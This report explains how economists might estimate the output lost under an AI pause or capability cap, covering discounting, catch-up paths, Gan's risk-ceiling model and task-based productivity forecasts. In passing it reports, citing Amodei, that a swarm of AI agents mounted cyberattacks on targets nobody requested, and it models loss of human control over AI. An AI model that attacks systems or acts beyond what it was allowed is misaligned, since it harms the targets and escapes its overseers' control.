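# Estimates of the economic value lost under an AI pause or a cap on AI capabilities

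## What is being estimated, and why few estimates exist

The economic value lost under an AI pause or a capability cap is how much less an economy would produce if governments or companies held artificial intelligence back. A pause is a temporary halt, or a severe slowing, of the training of more capable AI models, while people keep using existing ones. A capability cap is a lasting limit on how capable or autonomous AI systems may be. A government can set a cap directly, or indirectly by limiting the computing power that developers may use. In this report, "restriction" means either a pause or a cap. Both would mainly affect frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time.

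The economic value lost under a pause or cap is the difference in output between two possible futures, one without the restriction and one with it, added up over the years. At most one of these futures will happen, so nobody can observe the difference, and any estimate depends heavily on how well the estimator has modeled what doesn't happen.

### The economic terms

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. If a baker buys a dollar's worth of local flour and sells the loaf made from it for three dollars, GDP rises by three dollars, not four, because the price of the loaf already includes the cost of the flour.

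A restriction could lower the level of GDP or its growth rate, and the two have very different effects over time. If an economy growing by 2 percent a year loses 1 percent of its GDP once and then keeps growing at the same rate, it will be 1 percent smaller after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. If growth instead falls to 1 percent for those twenty years, the economy will be about 18 percent smaller. That fall in growth can be described as one percentage point or as 50 percent, so a reader who confuses percentage points with percent could think the effect is fifty times as large as it is.

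Economies grow by using more labour and capital, or by getting more out of what they have. Economists usually look for the effect of a new technology in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A workshop that made 100 chairs last year and makes 103 this year, with the same staff and tools, has raised its total factor productivity by 3 percent.

Losses in different years need a common unit. Economists discount later sums, counting them for less than sums today: at 5 percent a year, $100 due in twenty years is worth about $38 now. A stream of future amounts, each discounted and then added together, has a present value. Write U for output on the unrestricted path, R for output on the restricted path, r for the discount rate and t for the number of years from now. The gross loss L is then

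L = Σ (Uₜ − Rₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, would grow by 3 percent a year, but a restriction holds growth to 2 percent for two years. Output falls short by $0.3 trillion in the first year and about $0.6 trillion in the second. If the economy returns to its unrestricted path in the third year, the present value of the loss, at a 5 percent discount rate, is about $0.8 trillion. If growth returns to 3 percent after the same restriction but output never catches up, output stays about 2 percent below that path, and the present value of the loss over ten years is about $4.9 trillion.

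The loss is "gross" because it leaves out any harm the restriction prevents. The net loss is the gross loss minus the value of preventing that harm, and it may be negative.

GDP also misses part of what people gain from a product. If someone would pay $50 a month for an AI assistant but pays only $20, GDP records the $20 and omits the other $30, which economists call consumer surplus. This omission could matter a good deal for AI. If better models led to a cure for a common cancer, much of the benefit would be extra years of life, which add to GDP only to the extent that survivors work and spend.

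### Why the question is live

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory did so. The signatories did not estimate the economic cost of a pause, but they wrote of an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. This suggests that existing models would continue to produce economic value while better ones were delayed.

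People inside the AI industry revived the proposal in 2026. In June the AI company Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Semafor. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then defined "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. An economist could work with this definition because applying it requires specifying a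 capability level, a date and a place.

Amodei's own call followed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the 2023 idea "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so nobody could have made good use of the extra time. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had mounted cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The first reason could raise or lower an estimate of cost, because if AI is improving faster, each month of delay may prevent more harm but also forgo more output.

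Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, while President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, republished from The Conversation). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) went further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement.

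On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. They released a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. The clause does not set a growth rate or an amount of computing power. The bounds could amount to a pause or a capability cap, depending on how tight they were and how long they lasted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which quotes the clause, calls this the first bill to tackle pacing directly. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost at once, while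 most other measures would wait 18 months.

The people behind these proposals acknowledge that they have a cost. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", which Amodei expects to include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and much faster economic growth, but gave no figure for that growth. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei conceded that regulation makes products safer but can also reduce their benefits and discourage innovation. Amodei did put a figure on one of the dangers, writing that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but that figure is for harm avoided. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's safety frameworks,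 civil penalties and emergency authority, but does not estimate what any of them would cost the economy.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

"Current systems" here means the models that exist in December 2026, which are far more capable than those at issue in 2023. Amodei wrote this June that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but by this year were writing most of the code the big AI companies use, with similar gains in fields such as biology, mathematics, law and translation. Semafor reported that Claude was by then writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code and proposing research directions. The models can also act as agents, sometimes in large groups, and are so capable at finding security flaws that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, changed how governments and companies think about cybersecurity. In Amodei's judgement, AI cannot yet build its own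 successor without human intervention, and Lifland treats the automation of nearly all white-collar work as a future milestone. A restriction that began today would leave existing abilities in use and postpone or forbid these two advances.

### Four kinds of evidence

A direct estimate is a calculation of the output that would be lost under a specified restriction. Only direct estimates answer the question itself, and few exist. The two most explicit are a growth model from RAND, an American research organisation, and an investor's model of a two-year pause.

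Forecasts of how much AI will add to output or productivity over a period such as ten years are far more common than estimates of what a restriction would cost. To infer that cost from a forecast, a reader has to decide how much of the predicted gain depends on models that don't exist yet, and forecasters often give no guidance on this.

Researchers also measure what current AI does. They time workers with and without it, study firms that have adopted it, or run surveys. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains*, 44 percent said their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, and 37 percent reported a positive effect on earnings. These figures are self-reported, and the second does not measure how large the gains were. Still, the survey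 bears on the restricted path. If more than half of organisations have yet to spread AI through their operations, a process economists call diffusion, output could keep rising for years under a pause as they learn to use existing AI.

Share prices provide another kind of evidence, but they reflect expected profits rather than output. If AI companies lost $1 trillion of share value on the news of a restriction, that would be a rough measure of the future profits investors thought had been lost. The Conversation's article in EconoTimes suggests that a slowdown could benefit the leading laboratories, because they could concentrate on earning back what they have spent, and costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up. A laboratory's shares might therefore rise on news that made the economy as a whole poorer. Revenue is also an imperfect measure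 of lost output. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Amodei, explaining why restraint is hard, said there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made with AI. The revenue of AI companies can exceed the output that a restriction would cost, since some of it comes from models already on sale, or fall short of it, since customers keep part of the gain.

### "No AI" and "no better AI"

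Direct estimates are rare mainly because most forecasters compare an economy with AI to an economy without it. A pause or a cap would leave people with the AI they already have, so the right comparison is between an economy where AI keeps improving and one where it doesn't.

Suppose that ten years from now an economy would produce 100 without any AI, 106 if AI had been held at today's level while firms absorbed it, and 110 with unrestricted development. A forecaster who compares unrestricted AI with no AI reports a gain of 10, but the loss from a ten-year cap, in that tenth year, is 4. Using 10 as the cost of the cap wrongly includes the 6 that current systems would have delivered anyway.

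The opposite mistake, which is easier to miss, is to treat a forecast based on existing models as an estimate of the loss. Some forecasters use experiments on these models to estimate how many tasks AI can help with and how much time it saves on each. If they allow for no improvement in the models, their forecast covers only the value that a cap would leave in place. Even an accurate forecast of this kind doesn't measure the loss, which depends on what models that don't yet exist would do.

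Forecasters prefer the comparison with no AI because they can extend the growth trend from decades of data that predate these models. No such data exist for an economy where AI is frozen at today's level. The estimator must judge how far current systems would spread, and how much more people would learn to do with them, if the next model came late or never.

The level at which a cap would freeze AI also depends on when the cap starts. A lasting cap imposed in March 2023 would have allowed nothing better than GPT-4, so the loss would have included everything that later models have added. A new cap would leave most of those gains in place. An estimate made for one year's frontier therefore goes out of date with the next release, even if it was correct when it was made.

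Finally, the closest studies of particular restrictions tend to measure their effects in time. One of Amodei's proposals would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Lifland modelled this and projected a median delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research and development, and of three and a half to five months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work, with wide uncertainty around both. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has said it will try, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Delaying a single pretraining run (the first, large-scale stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this. Months are a sensible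 unit for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, but to convert them into dollars, an economist would have to estimate what a month of such automation is worth, and could not reliably infer the number of months from the length of the restriction alone.

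## Specifying the restriction and how long its effects last

The cost of a pause can't be estimated without specifying what must stop, what may continue, whom the restriction binds, how long it lasts, and what happens afterwards. The last of these is easy to overlook and can matter most. Two economists who agree about everything AI does for an economy could still produce loss estimates that differ more than twentyfold if one expects the economy to catch up after the pause and the other doesn't.

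### The five choices

A short forum post contains the most useful specification so far. Charlie Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much growth in GDP and in AI capabilities the world would lose over one year, five years or longer if frontier training stopped or slowed heavily. Guthmann imagined that people could still do the following:

- use the best existing models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would be open to everyone
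- fine-tune those models, meaning train them a little further, with each team limited to perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year
- improve the software around the models, such as the "harnesses" that give a model tools and instructions
- build new company structures and ways of working
- make the models cheaper to run, for instance by using data centres more efficiently

Each of these activities raises output on the restricted path and so reduces the loss. An estimate that leaves them out is for a much stricter policy than the one Guthmann described.

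Guthmann admitted that the question was still vague, and the list doesn't mention robotics or narrow AI, such as models that only design proteins. If a limit on computing power also covered these, the loss would include some drugs and warehouse robots that have little to do with the danger. The allowance for fine-tuning applies to each team, so a hundred teams could together use as much computing power every year as the original training run. That would lower the economic loss, but it might also undo part of the restriction. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay on pausing, warns that people could get dangerous capabilities out of existing models without an expensive new training run.

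Opening the weights is a separate policy from a pause. Users would still have to pay someone to run the models, as Amodei remarked in 2025 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, but they might pay less than they do now. Counting that saving would lower the estimated cost of the pause, even though a government could open the weights without one.

If AI models stopped improving, companies might also get more out of them than you would expect from how they use them now. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that the way the industry builds products "would change instantly" in that case. Spending six months building a product in isolation makes little sense at the moment, because a new model may change what is possible before the product is ready.

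Which activities would have to stop is equally unsettled. A ban on training new models would leave existing ones in use. A ban on releasing new models would delay customers' access but let a laboratory keep using the models internally, perhaps to build even better ones. A ban on use would take away existing benefits as well.

Lifland and colleagues describe four designs for a domestic restriction. In the simplest, companies must use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which amounts to a pause. In another, at least 70 percent of computing power goes to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. A third would let companies use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The last would limit the risk of existential catastrophe each company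 may create, for example to 1 percent a month. An estimate of the value lost under one design is of little use for estimating the loss under the others, or under the pacing that Amodei proposes, which would not halt training.

A restriction's cost and how long it can last both depend on which countries it binds. If one country pauses alone, its AI companies may lose business to foreign rivals, but its other firms may be able to buy better models from abroad, which they couldn't do if every country paused. *We're not ready* raises the possibility that a campaign for a pause would produce only a "partial pause", with rules in some countries but not others. Lifland and colleagues think China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so in their view a purely American restriction could provide at most about a year of extra time. An international agreement could provide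 years and potentially decades.

### A fixed length or a ceiling on risk

A government can fix the length of a pause in advance, or it can set a ceiling on risk and let developers proceed whenever the risk is below it. With a ceiling, the length of the delay depends on how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model of this problem. It covers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A laboratory has a supply of computing power that doubles every six months, and divides it among paying customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research produces stronger models, which speed up further capability research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later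 model less dangerous. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its monthly rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, Ḟ is the rate at which capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of operating a model of that capability, which accumulates each month. The term k(F) is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability rises, not how long the rise takes. While a pause lasts, it removes the danger of moving to a stronger model but not the danger of operating the current one.

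Gan took the main numbers from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. By the end, a model developed without safety knowledge would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving would take about three months if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to this work, so it would need at least 17.2 months to finish. If safety research were half as productive, the laboratory would need at least twice as long.

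Gan chose the ceiling so that it causes exactly 12 months of delay if safety research is as productive as the worked example implies, so that figure is an assumption. The informative results are the delays when research is less productive, which are 25 months at half the productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under a fixed 12-month pause, research productivity changes the remaining danger instead of the delay. Anyone estimating the economic cost of a ceiling on risk therefore needs a range of delays, and on these numbers the longest is more than four times the shortest.

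The longer wait does not always reduce risk, either. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the ceiling raises the total risk of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points compared with full speed, because a lower monthly risk that lasts for years can add up to a higher total. A 12-month pause that moves computing power into safety research lowers the total risk by about the same amount.

The model also measures what customers lose, but only in AI services, not GDP. At full speed, the laboratory gives customers 45 percent of its computing power. A pause that gave them all of it would at first raise the monthly value of their services by about half, because Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of computing power. Under Gan's formulas, full-speed development would take about 13 months to improve models enough to exceed that higher value. Customers would therefore be better off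 in every month of a one-year pause at the start, and would lose only afterwards.

Under Gan's main policies, the laboratory instead spends several months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path with a delay. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the cheapest such policy that meets the ceiling costs customers 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but 52 percent over two years. The five-year figure is so much lower because full service returns later, when AI services are worth far more.

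A regulator who wanted to be safe even if research were only 69 percent as productive would have to give up more, losing 13 percent of five-year value and everything customers would have received in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would then be 8 percent. Gan presents these figures as implications of one group's judgments, not as estimates. AI researchers in surveys that Gan cites put the risk at 5 to 10 percent rather than 75 percent.

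### Three shapes of loss

For a restriction of a given length, the loss can follow three basic paths. Suppose output is 100 today and would grow at an annual rate g of 3 percent without the restriction and at a rate c of 2 percent with it.

Under a permanent cap, the gap widens every year. After t years, output is below the unrestricted path by a proportion of

1 − ((1 + c) / (1 + g))ᵗ

After ten years, output is 121.9 instead of 134.4, or 9.3 percent lower. The gap grows to 17.7 percent after twenty years and 25.4 percent after thirty.

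A pause is different because growth recovers. If the restriction lasts D years and growth then returns to 3 percent, with no catch-up, the gap stops widening and stays at

1 − ((1 + c) / (1 + g))ᴰ

A two-year pause leaves output permanently 1.9 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The economy is then about eight months behind schedule, rather than two years, because other sources of growth continue during the pause. If growth ran at 2 percent during Gan's delays of 12, 25 or 52 months, the same formula gives a permanent shortfall of 1.0, 2.0 or 4.1 percent.

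A shortfall of 1.9 percent adds up because it recurs every year. Output is 1 lower in the first year and 2.05 lower in the second, and the shortfall then grows with the economy at 3 percent a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the losses over the first twenty years have a present value of 30.8, nearly a third of a year's output.

A loss that continues forever, growing at rate g and discounted at rate r, is worth its first amount divided by (r − g) one year before it begins. Here that is 2.05 / 0.02, or 102.5, at the end of the first year. Discounting that to today gives 97.6, and adding the first year's loss of 1.0 brings the total to 98.6. A two-year pause that lowers growth by one point a year could therefore cost 31 percent of a year's output or 99 percent, depending only on when the estimator stops counting. RAND's growth model stops in 2045, and *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*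 (Sytsma, 2025) puts the cost of forgoing autonomous AI until then at 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP.

If catch-up growth ran at about 4 percent for the two years after the pause, output would return to its unrestricted path at the end of the fourth year, and the total loss would be worth 3.7. If the gap took ten years to close, the loss would be about 11.

| Present value of the loss (today's output = 100) | Discount rate 4% | 5% | 7% |
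|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap, first twenty years | 168.5 | 148.5 | 116.5 |
| Permanent cap, endless horizon | 5,200 | 1,750 | 535 |
| Two-year pause without catch-up, first twenty years | 34.0 | 30.8 | 25.6 |
| Two-year pause without catch-up, endless horizon | 198.1 | 98.6 | 48.8 |
| Two-year pause, catch-up within two more years | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The discount rate hardly matters if the economy catches up quickly, because the losses all come early, but it has a very large effect if the loss is permanent and the horizon is endless. At a discount rate of 3 percent or less, the total loss from a pause without catch-up would be infinite, because the annual loss would grow at least as fast as the discount rate.

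How much catch-up to expect is therefore a central question, and the technology itself gives some reason to expect a good deal. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months, because computing power keeps doubling during the pause and research goes faster when it resumes. Lifland and colleagues expect something similar after an international agreement breaks down, but they see it as a danger, because a large stock of computing power that nobody had used to improve AI could lead to very fast progress.

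But Gan assumes that the supply of computing power grows at the same rate regardless of the restriction. A pause might discourage investors from building data centres, which would leave developers with less computing power to catch up once it ended. Even if the models did catch up, firms would need time to put them to use, so output could take much longer to catch up.

Catch-up can also happen without a speed-up if the gain from better AI is limited. Rinehart (2026), in testimony submitted to the US Senate's banking committee, uses a distinction from Baily and colleagues. Some technologies, like lightbulbs, raise productivity as they spread but stop adding to growth once everyone has them, while others improve the process of discovery.

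Suppose better AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for ten years and then nothing more. A permanent cap would leave output 9.3 percent lower from the tenth year on. A two-year pause would only postpone the ten years of faster growth, so the gap would close by the twelfth year. The present value of the pause's losses at a 5 percent discount rate would be about 17, even over an infinite horizon, instead of 98.6.

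If better AI speeds up discovery, assuming a small, constant shortfall may instead understate the loss. Suppose unrestricted growth is 3 percent for ten years, then jumps to 7 percent as AI begins to do most research. A pause that delayed this whole schedule by two years would leave output 1.9 percent lower at first, but 9.1 percent lower by the twelfth year, because the economy would miss two years of the faster growth. The shortfall stays small and constant only if the growth that AI contributes stays about the same.

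### Nine percent growth instead of ten

In the August 2025 interview on Cheeky Pint, the host, John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, suggested that the big risk might be slowing AI down and losing the welfare it could have brought. Amodei, who had spoken of AI producing economic growth of 10 percent a year, replied that the real trade-off was closer to accepting 9 percent and using the difference to "buy insurance against all of these risks". In the same answer, he rejected a pause as impossible. He called for pacing a year later.

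If growth fell from 10 to 9 percent a year for ten years, an economy that started at 100 would reach 236.7 instead of 259.4, which is 8.7 percent less. That is slightly below the 9.3 percent lost when growth falls from 3 to 2 percent, but the amount lost in the tenth year is larger, at 22.7 instead of 12.5, because the economy is larger. At a 5 percent discount rate, the present value of the ten years' losses is about two-thirds of a year's output at today's level. The slower economy would still have more than doubled, however, and it would reach 259.4 only about thirteen months later than the faster one.

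Amodei didn't say how long the slower growth would last. If it lasted two years and growth then returned to 10 percent, output would stay 1.8 percent lower than if growth had been 10 percent throughout. Amodei used the figures of 9 and 10 percent to illustrate a trade-off he thought acceptable. Nobody had calculated that any particular safety measure would lower growth by one percentage point.

An infinite time horizon stops making sense at such growth rates. With growth of 10 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, even a tiny proportional loss adds up to infinity. *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a forum post about the interview, offers one solution from a 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that growth cannot go on forever. If it continued at even 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy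 would need to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as all of modern society. Christiano concluded that our distant descendants will live after progress has ended, and that faster progress today will make little difference to them.

If so, output eventually catches up after every delay, and delays differ only in how long that takes. At a moderate discount rate, this has a limited effect on the estimated loss. Of the 98.6 lost in the main example, about 38 falls after the fiftieth year and about 15 after the hundredth, so most of the loss would remain even if growth ended a century from now. A lower discount rate places more of the loss in the distant future, so Christiano's argument removes more of it.

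### The trillion-dollar argument

Estimates of the value of economic progress in general give a reason to take even small delays seriously. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy supposes that growth in American income per person rises from 2 to 2.1 percent for one year, then returns to 2 percent. With GDP per person at about $90,000, the extra growth is worth $90 each, or $30.6 billion across 340 million people. Because technology builds on earlier technology, people keep getting the extra $90 in later years. The average American is about 40 and has perhaps 25 working years left, so the gain over that time totals $765 billion.

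Clancy then adds gains in health. Life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years per year. Growth of 2.1 percent is 5 percent faster than growth of 2 percent, and if medical progress also speeds up by 5 percent, everyone gains an extra 0.005 years of life, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 per year of life, a low official value, this comes to $479 billion and brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

Ignoring discounting makes the rough sum too high, while ignoring later generations and the growth of the $90 makes it too low. Clancy also built a fuller model, which gives $1.2 trillion under its default settings. An online version, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), simulates the economy for 300 years and measures a gain as the cash payment today that would leave people equally well off without the gain.

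Krier (2026) praised Clancy's article and applied the argument to AI, writing that talk of a pause brings to mind "the enormous cumulative value that would get lost over time", along with more people in absolute poverty and needless deaths from delayed medical advances. Krier allowed that some version of a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but gave no figure for its cost.

A two-year pause that lowered annual growth by one percentage point would cost twenty times as much as Clancy's 0.1-point reduction for one year. By the same method, that is roughly $15.3 trillion, excluding health. Clancy's rule is harder to apply to health. If growth fell from 2 to 1 percent, the rule would also halve the rise in life expectancy, although life expectancy was rising at the usual rate for decades before frontier models existed.

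The $15.3 trillion figure depends on the assumption that the lost growth never comes back. Clancy has good reason to assume that a gain lasts, because the example is a general advance in technology that later advances build on. But a pause in training leaves existing knowledge in place and delays something that developers already expect to build. If growth made up the two lost points over the following two years, the shortfall would be 1 percent of GDP in the first year, 2 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. Clancy's method would then give a loss of about $1.2 trillion.

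## Choosing the path the economy would follow without a restriction

The examples so far assume that a restriction lowers growth by one percentage point a year, which is possible only if AI would otherwise have added at least that much. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over a decade. If a restriction could lower growth by no more than that, the two-year pause in the main example would cost about 7 percent of a year's output instead of 99 percent.

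As before, U is output on the unrestricted path, and N is what the economy would produce without AI. As long as output under the restriction stays at or above N, the loss in any year can't exceed U − N. A restriction that set off a financial crisis could push output below N for a while, making the loss larger than this. Otherwise, the choice of unrestricted path sets the largest loss the estimate can produce. Assumptions about catch-up can change the loss more than twentyfold, but published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth differ several hundredfold.

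### The task formula

Many of the more moderate forecasts rest on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, if the cost of one activity falls slightly, the economy's total factor productivity rises by the proportional saving times that activity's share of spending. The calculation doesn't require knowing how workers use the time they save. If bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of spending and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

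Acemoglu applied this theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, adding up the savings across every task AI could help with. In its simplest form, the calculation is

productivity gain = labour's share of cost × task coverage × adoption share × saving per task

Task coverage is the share of the economy's work, weighted by cost, that AI can usefully do or assist. The adoption share is the portion of that work people use AI for, and the saving per task is the average proportion of cost AI saves when they use it. Labour's share matters because AI saves working time, but a firm still has to pay for its offices and equipment.

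MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool from a research centre that studies inequality and work, puts Acemoglu's inputs next to those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year. Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20 percent of the economy's work, that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of that work, and that it would cut costs there by 27 percent:

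0.535 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0066

Aghion and Bunel chose higher values throughout:

0.57 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.068

Over ten years, AI raises productivity by 0.66 percent with one set of inputs and 6.8 percent with the other. In a $30 trillion economy, these gains would be worth about $0.2 trillion and $2 trillion a year, respectively, by the end of the decade, before counting any extra investment.

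The two estimates differ tenfold because the formula multiplies together the differences in their inputs, none of which is more than threefold. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's coverage and changed nothing else, the estimate would have been 2.0 percent. Using only their adoption share would have given 1.4 percent, and using only their saving per task would have given 1.0 percent.

The gap between the two estimates is also less informative about the cost of a pause than it seems. Aghion and Bunel took their coverage from ratings of what GPT-4 could do with extra software around it, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Acemoglu was also writing about near-term adoption, and argued that most of the tasks then exposed to AI either were of low value or could not yet be done reliably by AI. Current models are much better than GPT-4,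 so a pause that began today might leave either gain intact.

A forecast of an economy in which AI keeps improving has to let its inputs change over time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does this for the saving per task. In experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people working with AI were already 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and each year of progress in frontier models was associated with an 8 percent fall in the time a task took. After five more years at that rate, a task would take 66 percent of the time it takes with current models, and the estimated productivity gain over the decade is about 20 percent.

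On these figures, AI already saves about 45 percent of the time on a task, and would save 64 percent after five years. If the saving per task is measured as the proportion of time saved, 2025 models alone could deliver about 70 percent of the later gain. The estimate also assumes that using AI is profitable wherever it helps, because running a model costs little compared with a professional's wages. That assumption leaves out the slow adoption that keeps Acemoglu's estimate low.

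### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account built on this formula in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. They divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who work in management, professional, sales and office roles, hold 62.4 percent of jobs. In their model, AI directly affects only these workers' tasks and affects everyone else, such as electricians and drivers, indirectly.

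In the model, AI can help a worker do a task faster or do the task alone, in which case capital replaces labour. Both lower the cost of the task. But the economy needs many kinds of work at once, so when AI makes contract review cheap, firms buy only somewhat more of it, and work that AI can't do takes up a larger share of spending. Some displaced cognitive workers have to find jobs in other occupations, which takes time and raises unemployment.

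The scenarios all start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026. AI covered 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and people used it for 10 percent of the work within them, so it took part in only 1.4 percent of all work. Korinek and colleagues then assumed three different sets of values for the start of 2030:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
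| Task coverage | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption share | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Date of the gain | after ten years | after ten years | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
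| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | – | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues give the saving per task in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), which the table converts to percentages. Their adoption share is the share of covered work that people do with AI by a given date, whereas Acemoglu's is the share that would be profitable to do with AI. Their modest scenario is still close to Acemoglu's forecast on every line, except that the gain arrives sooner.

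GDP rises much more than productivity does, because AI that replaces workers needs capital. In the substantial scenario, the economy has 13.8 percent more capital in 2030 than it would without AI, and this accounts for well over half of the gain in GDP. In the model, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth about half a year's GDP, which someone has to save or borrow from abroad. A pause would avoid some of this investment, so the fall in GDP would overstate what households lost in the early years, when much of the missing output would have been data centres rather than consumption.

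Who gains also depends on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower, other workers' wages are about a third higher, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. A restriction that prevented this scenario would therefore cost owners of capital a great deal and leave many cognitive workers better off, at least until 2030.

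Korinek and colleagues left out robotics, which is largely why they stopped at 2030. They also left out much of the feedback by which AI could speed up research. In their model, better AI raises the research budget by making the economy larger, but new ideas don't improve AI. AI's self-improvement can enter the model only through the assumed saving per task. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, and they call their estimates of this effect "likely a lower bound". They attached no probabilities to the scenarios and left out catastrophes, recessions and the value of AI that people use at home.

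The early stopping date matters because most of the loss from a pause without catch-up comes after the first few years. The gains of 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent are also relative to an economy with no AI, where GDP grows by 2 percent a year, so none of them is the loss from a pause.

### Forecasts outside these scenarios

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The range is wide partly because the article takes growth rates from some forecasts for the whole world or for dozens of countries and applies them to American GDP.

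The article also understates the gap between Acemoglu's forecast of 0.71 percent and an earlier scenario of Korinek's with 18 percent growth. It describes them as 25-fold apart, but Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years and Korinek's is for a single year. Acemoglu's forecast comes to about 0.07 percent a year, which makes the gap roughly 250-fold.

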